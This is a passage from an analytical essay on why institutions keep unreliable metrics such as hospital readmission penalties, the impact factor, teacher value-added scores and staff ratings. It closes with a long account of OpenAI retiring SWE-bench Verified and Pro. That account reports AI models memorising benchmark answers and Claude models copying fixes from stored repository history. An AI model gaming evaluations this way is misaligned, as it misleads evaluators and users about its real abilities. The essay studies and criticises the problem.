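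James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler (2021) tested when groups abandon a norm. Participants' preferences shifted gradually away from the established choice, but anyone who switched early paid a penalty for being different. A model with a tipping point correctly predicted whether a group would abandon the norm in 96% of cases. Many groups kept a harmful norm even when they could set the penalty themselves, because they set it too high. Helping participants reach a common understanding of the benefits of change allowed most groups to abandon the norm.

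A determined minority can also start the change. Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) recruited ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, pairs of players earned money if they gave a face in a photograph the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers introduced players who always used a different one. These players changed the convention when they made up about 25% or more of the group, but not when they made up less.

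In the simple switching game, by comparison, the tipping point is 50% when the two metrics are equally good. A smaller minority could succeed in the experiment because its members never switched, while everyone else adjusted to their recent partners. A player who met several minority members in a row might switch and then influence the next partners they met.

The 25% figure does not apply directly to a research field. Participants had no reason to prefer one name to the other, and a wrong guess cost them a few cents. Researchers who stopped submitting to a leading conference would risk their next job, so few might keep refusing long enough to persuade the rest. On the other hand, a clearly better metric would give the others a reason to switch that the new name in the experiment did not.

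People may even punish others for abandoning a norm that they themselves dislike. In two experiments by Robb Willer, Ko Kuwabara and Michael Macy (2009), one using a wine tasting and the other the evaluation of an academic text, participants who had gone along with a group's mistaken opinion then publicly criticised the one person who disagreed. The researchers argue that participants did so to make their own agreement look sincere. In a third study, observers did take such criticism as a sign of real belief.

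False enforcement makes pluralistic ignorance harder to detect. If a few reviewers privately doubt a benchmark but criticise papers that omit it, authors will conclude that reviewers value the benchmark and keep reporting it. The doubters then see more papers using it and become more cautious about admitting their doubts.

### How well the experiments support each cause

Outcome bias has the firmest support. It held up in a large replication, appeared when real money was at stake, and affected people with no connection to the case. Coordination also has good support, but partly because the researchers wrote the benefits of conformity into the rules of their games. The games show how people behave once those benefits exist. Only evidence from a firm's or laboratory's own field can show whether it would really lose much by changing its metric first.

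The evidence for the sunk cost explanation is weaker than its reputation suggests. People sometimes judge evidence more leniently when they are responsible for a past choice, but experiments often fail to find the basic effect, which may partly reflect honest differences of opinion. The results behind the identity explanation are even less certain, except perhaps the finding that people forget bad news about themselves. Surrogation is plausible and would be easy to counter, but the main evidence comes from one research team. These experiments barely test self-interest, since people who profit from a metric don't need to be biased to defend it.

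None of the experiments tested whether people in charge of a real incentive metric change it after being told that it is mostly noise. A company with many branches that set their own bonuses could run such a test. It could send an audit of the bonus formula to a random half of the branch managers and compare the two groups' formulas a year later. Among the managers who received the audit, it could remind some of the findings when bonuses were due and tell others how many of their colleagues also doubted the formula. If the reminder led the most managers to change their formulas, forgetting or outcome bias would be a likely cause of persistence, while a strong response to colleagues' doubts would point to coordination.

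## What people inside the institutions say

Surveys and interviews reach people whose work depends on a real metric, though they cannot isolate a cause as an experiment can. If those people privately doubt the metric but use it anyway, their answers are evidence against the identity explanation.

### Computer scientists and AI leaderboards

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer scientists about leaderboards for language models. Three worked on natural language processing, the field that studies such models. Two worked on human-computer interaction, two on computer systems and privacy, and one in another area. Five were doctoral students, two were postdoctoral researchers and one was a master's student. They were recruited from the University of Waterloo's computer science department and through participants' contacts, and some already knew the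 interviewer.

Each interview lasted 30 to 45 minutes and covered real decisions, such as the person's most recent choice of a model for a project. Sadeghi, then a master's student who used leaderboards himself, conducted all the interviews, labelled passages in the transcripts by topic and grouped the labels into themes. Participants could correct a summary of their own interview, but no second researcher checked the labels.

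According to the paper, all eight participants distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as rough guides. One described a ranking as a way "to somehow limit my search space". Seven chose models mainly on recommendations from people they trusted, and one said 90% of choices were made this way. Seven also knew that developers can tune a model to a fixed test.

This combination is close to what is optimal under Holmström's theory, though Sadeghi and colleagues call it a paradox. A noisy ranking can help shorten a long list of models even if it is a poor basis for the final choice.

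The interviews also varied more than the paper's summary implies. Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, so they could hardly have kept using them despite doubts. The interviewer showed participants examples of leaderboards, and the interview guide called for him to explain that small changes can reverse a ranking if they didn't already know, so some of the distrust may have begun during the interview. The paper's tally lists this kind of scepticism in six interviews and the use of leaderboards to narrow a search in only three.

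Career concerns mattered mainly to the three language-processing researchers. All three said that reviewers expect authors to compare their methods with the top models, which one called "a tradition". The researchers in human-computer interaction and in systems reported no such pressure. Reviewers in human-computer interaction accept papers that use older models, and reviewers in systems care more about theoretical guarantees, such as proofs of privacy.

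Eight interviews cannot show how common these views are. Even in a random sample, there is about a 5% chance that all eight people would agree if only 69% of the population did. For a group of three, the chance is the same if only 37% of the population agreed. The difference between fields is harder to dismiss as chance. If the three people who felt pressure were a random three of the eight, the probability that they would be the three language-processing researchers is 1 in 56.

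That difference fits the coordination explanation, because researchers made the comparison where others demanded it. But Sadeghi and colleagues did not interview the reviewers. The reviewers may believe in the rankings, or they may doubt them too and ask for the comparison because they think everyone else expects it.

People who build benchmarks can also be sceptical of them. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, which test whether AI models behave harmfully. Those in industry said they did not use published benchmarks to evaluate the safety of their own companies' products. They relied on user logs, user feedback and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. One developer thought companies often publicise safety benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", which would make them metrics kept for appearances.

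Four of the five volunteers had not updated their benchmarks since publication and had no plans to, although the sunk-cost explanation predicts that people will keep investing in a metric they created. One had meant to, but lost the incentive because he never learned whether anyone used his. An outdated benchmark can therefore remain in circulation without anyone defending it, because nobody has a reason to repair or retire it. Five volunteers are too few to show how often this happens, and Li and colleagues warn that participants may have wanted to appear competent.

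### Hospital leaders and Medicare's measures

Surveys of hospitals have been much larger. For *Opinions on the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program* (2016), Joynt and colleagues sent questionnaires to 1,600 hospitals that Medicare could penalise for excess readmissions, and 992 replied between June 2013 and December 2014. Most respondents were directors of case management, quality officers or medical officers, and only 2.5% were chief executives.

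About 66% of the hospital leaders surveyed by Joynt and colleagues said the readmission penalties had a significant or great impact on their hospital's efforts to reduce readmissions, but only 42.5% thought the programme was likely to improve quality. Their main complaints were about systematic error. Around three-quarters said the penalties didn't properly account for differences in patients' social and economic circumstances, and a similar share said this about medical complexity. Joynt and colleagues report no question about chance, so their results cannot show whether hospital leaders knew how much luck affected the penalties.

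Among leaders whose hospitals had received large penalties, 74.7% said the penalties were "much too large", compared with 65.2% at hospitals with no penalty. Self-interest may explain the gap. It could also explain why most leaders at unpenalised hospitals objected, but only if they feared future penalties. The programme pays no bonuses, so they had little to gain from defending it, and a run of bad luck could have cost them money the following year.

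These answers give little evidence of why the metric survives, because hospitals cannot opt out of a penalty that Congress requires. An earlier survey is more useful because it covered a choice hospitals make themselves. In *Attitudes of hospital leaders toward publicly reported measures of health care quality*, Lindenauer, Lagu and colleagues (2014) asked leaders about the measures on Medicare's public website, such as death rates, readmissions and patients' experience of care. Of the 630 hospitals surveyed, 380 replied, and 87.1% of those included their performance on the public measures in their annual goals.

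AcademyHealth, a US organisation for health services research, notes in a commentary on the survey that fewer than half of these leaders thought the death or readmission measures assessed quality well. Many also thought random variation might affect the measures as much as a hospital's policies did. If 87.1% used public measures in their goals and more than half did not think these two measures assessed quality well, then at least 37% did both (87.1 + 50 − 100). Some of them may have based their goals on other measures they trusted more.

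The survey also suggests why hospitals paid attention to numbers their leaders doubted. About 77% of hospitals agreed that death rates influenced their reputation, and 70% said the same of readmissions. A hospital has reason to care about its score if patients or trustees believe it, even if its managers do not. More than 70% also agreed that reporting these measures stimulated improvement, which may be why some leaders kept them in their goals.

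Quality officers were less likely than chief executives and medical officers to think the measured differences were large enough to tell hospitals apart. This fits poorly with the identity explanation, because quality officers' professional pride is the most likely to depend on these scores. They may know the data better or have more experience explaining bad results.

### Universities and the journal impact factor

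A journal's impact factor is roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year. Its creator, Eugene Garfield, said it was not suitable for judging individuals. The main problem with using it that way is systematic error, because every article in a journal gets the same number regardless of quality.

*Use of the Journal Impact Factor in academic review, promotion, and tenure* (McKiernan, Schimanski and colleagues, 2019) searched 864 documents about promotion from 129 universities in the United States and Canada. Thirty universities mentioned the impact factor or a closely related term, including 40% of the research-intensive universities in the sample. Of those 30, 26 had at least one document that supported its use, four had at least one that urged caution, and none had one that prohibited it.

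One institute at Loyola University scored a candidate's article by multiplying the journal's impact factor by the number of times other researchers had cited the article. An article with ten such citations would score 30 in a journal with an impact factor of 3, and 300 in a journal with an impact factor of 30.

Niles, Schimanski and colleagues (2020), in *Why we publish where we do*, surveyed 338 academics, 65% of whom had served on a committee for review, promotion or tenure (a permanent post). Respondents rated, from 1 (not important) to 6 (very important), how much various factors mattered to them when choosing a journal, and then how much they thought the same factors mattered to their peers.

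| Factor | Own rating | Rating they expected from peers |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pay or funding for publishing in certain journals | 1.94 | 2.79 |
| How often the journal is cited | 3.87 | 4.57 |
| Impact factor | 4.29 | 4.77 |
| Reaching the right readers | 5.02 | 4.60 |
| Free public access to the article | 3.29 | 2.73 |
| A journal they regularly read | 4.48 | 4.45 |

If the respondents are typical academics, the two columns should roughly agree, because the respondents are describing peers like themselves. Niles and colleagues suggest that academics may overestimate how much their colleagues care about prestige. That would be pluralistic ignorance, the same false belief about others that sustained bad norms in Smerdon and colleagues' experiment.

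But Niles and colleagues acknowledge that people like to see themselves as better than their peers, and the pattern in the table fits that explanation at least as well. Respondents rated themselves as less interested than their peers in money and citations, and more interested in readers and public access. The gap almost disappears for journals they regularly read, where neither answer is more flattering. Their own average rating for the impact factor was also above the scale's midpoint of 3.5, so they were not rejecting it.

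Tenured academics, who were far more likely to have served on promotion committees, gave the impact factor 4.18, and the others gave it 4.61. Niles and colleagues infer that junior researchers may be chasing a number that matters less to promotion committees than they think. However, the question was about where respondents sent their own papers, and a professor with a secure job can ignore the impact factor when submitting an article but still hold a low one against a candidate.

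*The evaluation of scholarship in academic promotion and tenure processes*, a review of research on promotion, gives a more practical reason. Committees often assess many candidates, and not every member is an expert in each candidate's field. Checking a journal's standing takes much less time than judging the articles. Lewis (2019), in *Why Do P&T Committees Keep Hiring the Journal Impact Factor?*, similarly asks what the metric does for a committee. This explanation doesn't require committee members to hold false beliefs or to be protecting their pride. It resembles the argument that a poor metric may be worth keeping when a better one is too expensive, except that the committee saves the time and the candidates bear the consequences of the errors.

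Difficulty coordinating probably also helps keep these metrics in place. Aubert Bonn and Pinxten (2021), in *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 1)*, interviewed funders, university leaders, editors and researchers, among others, about how science judges success. Its companion, *Rethinking success, integrity, and culture in research (part 2)*, found a strong conflict between the work that advances science and the work that makes a researcher successful. It concluded that change would take "broad coordination" because no single group controls the whole system.

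### Managers and performance appraisals

Leaders seem to have fewer doubts about staff appraisals than employees do. Anderson and Morrow, in *Job performance reviews 'outdated and often pointless,' researchers say*, cite a 2024 Betterworks survey in which most workplace leaders rated their performance management systems highly. Among employees, 44% called them a "significant failure".

Identity could explain this gap, since many leaders presumably earned their positions through good appraisals. Sunk cost could also explain it, if they chose the system themselves. But employees with poor ratings also have a reason to complain, and Betterworks, which sells performance-management software, benefits from evidence that existing systems disappoint. The questions also concerned the system as a whole, and a manager may approve of it while privately regarding the scores they give their own staff as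 little better than guesses.

Anderson and Morrow also describe an analysis by Cornell University researchers of why traditional appraisals survive. Organisations have tied appraisals to pay and promotion, regard them as objective even when they aren't, and take a long time to revise them. The tie to pay and promotion and the slow revision would discourage change even if every manager distrusted the ratings.

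### How much weight the answers can bear

If people privately doubt a metric they keep, the identity explanation is less likely, but how much less depends on whether their doubts are sincere. Suppose 20% of people who keep a metric because of identity privately doubt it, compared with 70% of those who keep it for coordination. If the two causes start out equally likely, finding one person who sincerely doubts the metric raises the probability of coordination to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2), or about 78%.

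Researchers, though, may express scepticism about metrics to sound well informed. If half of those with no doubts would tell an interviewer they had some, the two figures become 60% and 85%, and the probability of coordination is only about 59%.

People's doubts about a metric are even less useful for telling whether they keep using it to coordinate with others or out of self-interest. An author who reports a comparison that reviewers expect is following a shared convention and also protecting their own chance of publication. To tell which matters more, a researcher would have to see whether the author kept reporting the comparison after reviewers stopped asking for it.

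People may also be unaware of their own motives, or unwilling to admit them. Few managers would tell an interviewer that they keep a metric because they chose it, or because it makes them look skilled. The students in Schultze and colleagues' experiment who judged unwelcome reports more harshly could have truthfully said that they had looked at both sides. So the fact that people rarely mention identity or sunk cost in their own accounts is only weak evidence against either cause.

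Interviewers could learn more by comparing people than by asking them to explain their own behavior. The two hospital surveys compared leaders' views with their hospitals' results, but none of these studies tested the sunk-cost explanation by comparing people who chose a metric with people who inherited it.

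## Metrics that were withdrawn, and what followed

Organisations sometimes drop a metric, and the order of events can show why they had kept it. If a metric's own designers withdraw it, sunk cost probably had little influence on them. If one large user stops using it and the rest soon follow, they were probably keeping it to compare results. If nothing changes until a court or legislature intervenes, the people in charge either wanted the metric or had no power to drop it. These histories exclude every metric that survived, so they are better evidence of how metrics end than of why most survive.

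### Teacher value-added scores

From 2009 the US government offered states grants, and later exemptions from the No Child Left Behind Act, partly in return for judging teachers by their pupils' progress. According to the National Council on Teacher Quality, a research and advocacy group, 15 states required teachers' evaluations to include evidence of that progress in 2009, and 43 did in 2015. Value-added scores were the most elaborate measure of progress, and some school districts used them to award bonuses and dismiss teachers.

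Researchers had already shown that the scores were unstable. In 2009 Daniel McCaffrey and colleagues found that Florida maths teachers' scores in consecutive years had correlations of 0.2 to 0.5 in primary schools and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools. If the correlation between years is 0.35, a three-year average has a reliability of (3 × 0.35) / (1 + 2 × 0.35), or about 0.62. Sheri Lederman, a teacher in New York State, scored 14 out of 20 for her pupils' progress one year and 1 out of 20 the next. A judge threw out the second rating in 2016.

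The scores did carry information, since Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff found in 2014 that pupils whose teachers had high value-added scores earned more as adults. A state therefore had some evidence for keeping the scores, but it still had to decide whether they were good enough to justify ending a teacher's career.

Houston's school district bought its teacher scores from SAS, a software company that kept its formula and code secret, and several teachers and their union sued. In May 2017 a federal judge let part of the case go to trial because teachers who might lose their jobs had no meaningful way to check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly, which could violate their right to due process. The judge rejected a separate argument that the scores were too inaccurate for a government to use at all, reasoning that the US constitution lets governments use crude tools.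 The district settled that October and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

The Houston teachers won because the formula was secret, not because the scores were noisy. A published formula that was just as noisy would probably have survived the lawsuit. UnitedHealthcare won its case in a similar way, by showing that Medicare had broken its own testing rules.

Congress had more influence than the courts. In December 2015 it replaced No Child Left Behind with a law that bars the federal education department from dictating how states evaluate teachers. By 2019 the number of states that required evidence of pupils' progress in teacher evaluations had fallen from 43 to 34.

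Four-fifths of the states kept the metric after federal pressure ended, which suggests they had some reason besides satisfying federal officials. The figures don't identify that reason. Some legislators may have believed in the scores, and others may have been reluctant to abandon a system that had taken years of political effort. Inertia could also explain much of it, because many states had written the requirement into their own laws. The need to coordinate with other states explains little, since a state can evaluate its teachers without copying its neighbours.

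States that gave test scores less weight usually gave more to classroom observations and locally chosen goals. This was probably not an improvement. Grover Whitehurst, Matthew Chingos and Katharine Lindquist found in 2014 that observers gave better marks to teachers whose pupils had arrived with higher scores, a systematic error. Observation marks also barely distinguished between teachers. Matthew Kraft and Allison Gilmour studied 24 states that had reformed their evaluations and found that most gave fewer than 1% of teachers the lowest rating.

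States that withdrew the metric probably lost little, because a national study by Joshua Bleiberg and colleagues found that the evaluation reforms had no detectable effect on pupils' achievement on average. Washington, DC, was an exception. It cut the weight of value-added scores from 50% to 35% in 2012 but kept large rewards and the threat of dismissal. Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff found in 2015 that teachers who had narrowly received a low rating were more likely to leave, and that those who stayed improved. These results can't be attributed to value-added scores alone, because the city's ratings also relied heavily on classroom observations.

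### Payment indicators for general practices

Since 2004, British general practices have earned part of their income by meeting targets for patient care, such as checking blood pressure or giving advice about exercise. In April 2014 the government and the doctors' union agreed to cut the English scheme from 900 points to 559 and put most of the money into practices' basic funding. They did this to reduce box-ticking, not because an audit had shown that the targets rewarded noise. Renegotiating the contract every year made the change easier, whereas ending a Medicare scheme takes an act of Congress.

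Mark Minchin and colleagues (2018) used electronic records from 2,819 English practices with more than 20 million patients to compare 12 indicators that had lost their payments with six that had kept them. Recorded performance fell on all 12 within a year and hardly changed on the other six, so a general decline in English practices cannot explain the result.

The size of the fall depended on how the information reached the record. Recorded lifestyle advice for patients with high blood pressure fell by 62.3 percentage points. A doctor or nurse has to enter that advice by hand, so many may have kept giving it without recording it. Laboratory results update the record automatically, and the falls there were much smaller, such as 12.1 points for thyroid tests in patients with an underactive thyroid. Minchin and colleagues concluded that much of the decline was probably in record-keeping but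 that some patients were also getting less care.

Scotland went further and abolished its version of the scheme in 2016. Daniel Morales and colleagues (2023) compared it with England, which kept the rest of its indicators. Three years later, Scotland's performance had fallen behind England's on 10 of 16 measures. In several patient groups, the share with controlled blood pressure had dropped by more than 10 percentage points relative to England. This drop is harder to attribute to a change in record-keeping, although practices that measure blood pressure less often will also record fewer good readings.

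These results support Holmström's argument that a metric can motivate useful work even if it is a poor way to rank people. They also make continued payment for an unreliable indicator weaker evidence of a mistake, because the institution may know, or reasonably suspect, that the work would stop without the payment. But the British indicators were not removed because they were noisy, and neither country replaced its withdrawn indicators with a better measure of the same care. The studies show the harm from removing a payment altogether, which could be much greater than the harm from reducing it.

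### Firms that dropped annual ratings

Private firms can change how they rate their staff without a legislature's approval, and several well-known ones have done so. Adobe abolished annual reviews in 2012, and in 2013 Microsoft stopped requiring managers to rank employees against one another.

Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, is the clearest example of an organisation acting on evidence of noise. Marcus Buckingham, a consultant, and Ashley Goodall, then a Deloitte executive, described the change in *Harvard Business Review* in 2015. Deloitte had found that its staff spent nearly two million hours a year on ratings. Buckingham and Goodall also cited Scullen and colleagues' finding that ratings mostly reflect something other than the person being rated. Deloitte replaced the annual rating with four short questions that a team leader answers about each member at the end of a project.

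More frequent ratings reduce noise much more when different people give them. If a single leader's rating has a reliability of 0.25, the average of four leaders' ratings has a reliability of (4 × 0.25) / (1 + 3 × 0.25), or about 0.57. Four ratings from the same leader would reduce noise much less, because a harsh leader's ratings would all be too low. Deloitte's consultants often change teams, so the new system suits Deloitte better than it would a firm where people work for one manager all year.

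Some firms soon brought ratings back. Peter Cappelli and Anna Tavis described several of them in the same magazine in 2016, and the firms' reasons differ:

- **Intel** ran a two-year trial in which employees received feedback but no score. Managers had no trouble telling good performers from weak ones or dividing up the money for pay rises. Executives restored the scores anyway, because they believed that ratings encouraged healthy competition.
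- **Medtronic**, a maker of medical devices, had given up ratings years earlier and restored them after buying a company that still used them.
- **PwC**, another accounting firm, went back to scoring client-facing staff on five skills. The pressure came mostly from employees, especially those hoping to become partners, who wanted to know where they stood.
- **Deloitte** itself returned to placing people in four categories every quarter.

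Medtronic's decision looks like small-scale coordination, since two merged workforces are easier to manage with one system. Ambitious staff at PwC may have acted out of self-interest, expecting to score well, or they may simply have wanted information that the firm had stopped giving them. Intel is the most telling case because its executives went back to the old method even though a trial they had paid for gave them evidence that the firm could set pay without the scores. They might have been attached to the system under which they had risen. They might also have been right about competition, which the trial's results on pay could not settle.

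After a firm drops ratings, a manager who has to divide a bonus pool still compares people, and if no form records the comparison, employees cannot see it or challenge it. CEB, a firm that sold advice to personnel departments, surveyed thousands of employees in 2016 and reported that those without ratings thought less of their conversations with their managers. This is weak evidence, because firms that drop ratings may differ from others in other ways. But the firms that brought ratings back seem to have had the same difficulty, because they had removed a noisy score without finding a better way to tell people how they were doing.

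### How OpenAI recommended and then rejected two coding benchmarks

OpenAI created a benchmark, retired it, recommended a successor and rejected that too, all in under two years. Its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (August 2024) presented the benchmark as a cleaned-up version of an older one. OpenAI needed it partly for safety decisions, because a model's ability to complete programming tasks without human help helped determine its official risk level under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking dangerous capabilities. Other developers soon made reporting their scores a standard part of product launches.

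OpenAI audited the benchmark after the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the models or the remaining tasks were at fault. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of 138 difficult tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests accepted only a particular way of writing the solution. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the task description. One task description covered a single mathematical bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three bugs.

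The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* exaggerated the finding by reporting that 59.4% of the whole benchmark was flawed. OpenAI had reviewed only 138 of the 500 tasks, which it picked because its model kept failing them. It found flaws in 82 of those, or about 16% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, since nobody had reviewed the other 362 tasks. Even 16% was well above the error rate of 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research group that tests models, had estimated.

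The leaked answers were a harder problem. OpenAI used another model to question three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could recall some of the reference fixes, the solutions that human programmers had written. Google's model reproduced one, down to the line numbers, from little more than the task's identification number. OpenAI could have deleted the 82 faulty tasks, much as it had filtered the original benchmark in 2024, but it could not remove the leaked answers to the remaining tasks from the models.

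On February 23, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 public tasks from Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. OpenAI had checked Pro for leaked answers and found fewer than in Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete reference fix. It did not report any review of Pro's tests like the one that had found Verified unsuitable.

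An independent auditor had done such a review of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, and warned on an internet forum the next day that Pro was much worse than Verified. Many of Pro's tests barely checked whether the requested feature worked. In one task, Scale had copied tests from a version of the software that still had a bug, so a model could pass only by reproducing it.

Pro spread despite the warning. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, added it to a public dashboard because developers were already moving to it. They were moving because the best models were close to the maximum score on Verified. CAIS found a serious flaw in the set-up that let a model copy the correct fix from the project's stored history or the internet. It hid the history, blocked access to the code-hosting site GitHub and published its repairs, but warned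 that the official copies might still have the same flaw.

In May, VentureBeat reported that the data company Datacurve had caught Anthropic's Claude models reading the answers in this way. Datacurve had a reason to criticise Pro because it had built a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, but CAIS had independently found the same weakness.

Anthropic reported scores on both of the older benchmarks when it launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June. The table shows some of the scores that R&D World, a trade magazine, collected from the developers.

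| Model | Developer | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 95.5% | 80.3% |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Not reported | 58.6% |

Scores on Verified are higher than OpenAI's audit suggests is possible. If the 82 faulty tasks were unsolvable, no model could pass more than 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. Mythos 5 passed about 478, which must include at least 60 of the faulty ones. It may have remembered the answers or guessed the unstated requirements from the surrounding code. Only guessing the requirements would be a programming skill, and the score doesn't show which it did.

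In July OpenAI published its own audit of Pro. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks for review. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Five experienced engineers reviewed each task separately and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions asked for one space while the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail.

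Nearly all of these faults are systematic errors, so running the benchmark more often would not remove them. Strict tests make a model look worse than it is, while lenient tests and copied answers make it look better.

The scores show that the second kind mattered. The best models passed 80.3% of Pro's tasks, or about 587. The engineers judged only 482 tasks sound, so those models must have passed at least 105 broken ones. The agents found fewer broken tasks, but by their count the models still passed at least 56 of them. Sampling error is a separate problem and small by comparison.

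### What developers and evaluators used afterwards

This time OpenAI asked for new benchmarks that experienced programmers would write specifically to test models, rather than naming a successor. The field did not immediately settle on a single replacement.

Anthropic kept both old benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, a little longer. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, has a section on them alongside sections on the newer DeepSWE and FrontierCode. FrontierCode comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, and tests whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code. Keeping the old tests while adding new ones takes little effort and lets readers compare a new model with its predecessors.

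Later launches show a split between large and small developers, though the examples are few.

| Date in 2026 | Developer and model | Coding benchmarks reported |
|---|---|---|
| September 10 | Cognition, SWE-2 | FrontierCode 1.1, DeepSWE and two versions of Terminal-Bench |
| By October 16 | Reflection, Beam 1.0 | SWE-bench Pro (66.1%) |
| By November 6 | Ornith, Ornith 1.5 | SWE-bench Pro, in a "no-hack" version (76.9%) |
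| November 9 | Anthropic, Fable 5.2 | FrontierCode 2.0 (49.1%) |

The first row comes from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) and the last from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The middle two come from LLM Reference, which collects published scores. The table lists only the scores relevant here, so these developers may have reported others.

A small developer has practical reasons to stay with Pro. Anyone can download its public tasks, and many older models have a score on it. FrontierCode's tasks are private, so a developer probably needs help from Cognition or a licensed tester to use them. Small developers' models also tend to look better on Pro. On FrontierCode 2.0, the two models that came last, both from Chinese developers, scored under 20%. Small developers will therefore probably be the last to leave Pro, for reasons of coordination, self-interest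 and ease of access.

Evaluators, who don't have a model to promote, responded in different ways. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed" but still publishes results there. It had finished a major upgrade of its testing software for the benchmark on February 12, eleven days before OpenAI's announcement, and had re-tested important models. The label fits an effort to keep the metric for information while discouraging people from attaching stakes to it. The timing could suggest sunk cost, but that explanation fits less well because a warning label does little to justify an investment.

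Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, went to the other extreme. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records that its index began in May 2026 with a difficult version of Pro as one of three parts. Since then, the company has changed that part three times:

1. In June it replaced Pro with DeepSWE, because some models had copied answers from the stored history.
2. In October it replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode 1.1.
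3. In November it replaced that with its own implementation of FrontierCode 2.0.

The June change alone reordered the products at the top. OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Codex had scored only 31 on Pro, the part that was replaced. If the index gave its three parts equal weight, as it does now, an 11-point rise means Codex's score on that part rose by 33 points, to about 64. A team whose bonus depended on its place in the index could have gained or lost it because an evaluator chose a different test, even if neither product had changed.

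Artificial Analysis used four sets of programming tasks in seven months, and after each switch, new results could not be compared with earlier ones. This is closer to what Farrell and Saloner call "excess momentum" than to its opposite, "excess inertia". However, the company had a good reason for the first change, and each successor had better protection against cheating than Pro.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes how much work that protection takes. More than 20 open-source programmers wrote 132 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each, or more than 5,280 hours in total. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the one the project originally accepted, because human and automated reviewers found problems in the originals. Cognition also built checks for copied answers. Artificial Analysis uses the same checks and gives an attempt a score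 of zero if they show that the model looked up the real fix.

FrontierCode 2.0 is therefore probably less prone to the faults that got the two older benchmarks withdrawn. It also separates the leading models more widely than its predecessor. But a language model grades part of each answer, outsiders can't easily audit the private tasks, and 132 tasks leave more room for sampling error than 731. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, a difference that chance could easily produce. Pro also looked better than its predecessor before anyone had reviewed its tests closely.

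### Why OpenAI gave up its own benchmark

OpenAI paid for the audit that discredited SWE-bench Verified and published the results, even though it had hired 93 programmers to build the benchmark, put its name on it and used it in safety decisions. The sunk-cost explanation predicts that the company would have defended the benchmark. Five months later, OpenAI admitted that its advice about Pro had been wrong as well, a kind of public reversal that, according to Staw, people avoid.

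This is evidence against sunk cost, but OpenAI gave up less than it seems. The benchmark had been in use for 18 months, and it was becoming less useful for comparing the best models because their scores were bunched near 80%. OpenAI could also present the retirement as a sign of progress. The auditors may not have been the people who designed the benchmark. A harder test of the sunk-cost explanation would be a case where a company withdrew a metric soon after adopting it, while it was still useful for publicity. The July retraction comes closer to that, though Pro was another company's product.

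Coordination explains what happened between February and July better than it explains the original retirement. OpenAI could stop publishing a number without anyone's agreement, but it asked other developers to stop at the same time and named a benchmark for them all to move to. CAIS and Artificial Analysis adopted Pro although an audit of its tasks was already public, apparently because they cared more about using the same benchmark as everyone else than about having its tests checked first. CAIS did take care, as its repairs show. It examined how models might cheat, but it still relied on Scale's judgement about what counted as a correct answer.

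OpenAI's influence was limited, though as a large user it may have sped up a move that was already under way. Developers had begun to drop Verified before February because scores were close to the maximum, and Anthropic continued to report Verified scores for at least five months after OpenAI stopped. Anthropic was also citing FrontierCode in June, before OpenAI rejected Pro.

Self-interest could explain the timing. The Decoder pointed out that leaked answers can make OpenAI's rivals look better, especially developers of open models, so retiring the benchmark might help OpenAI. The scores on Pro fit this suspicion, since OpenAI recommended Pro when its models were competitive on it and rejected it after they fell far behind. In the spring, by the developers' own figures, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 57.7% to 53.4%. By June, GPT-5.5 trailed Fable 5 by more than 21 points.

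But an honest evaluator would also have examined Pro after its best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. And OpenAI chose to publish evidence that its own models had memorised answers to Verified. Whatever OpenAI's motives, the faults in Pro were real, and the independent auditor had found many of them in February, when OpenAI was still recommending the benchmark.

A company's motives are easier to judge when it replaces a benchmark on which it is doing well, as Cognition did in October when it replaced FrontierCode 1.1 with FrontierCode 2.0. Among the eight models for which Cognition published both results, its own SWE-2 fell from third, with 50.0%, to sixth, with 23.9%. A company that cared only about promoting its model would have kept the old version. But Cognition also gains when others adopt its benchmark, and Artificial Analysis switched to the new version the following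 month.

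## How AI labs and evaluators can revise metrics that careers depend on

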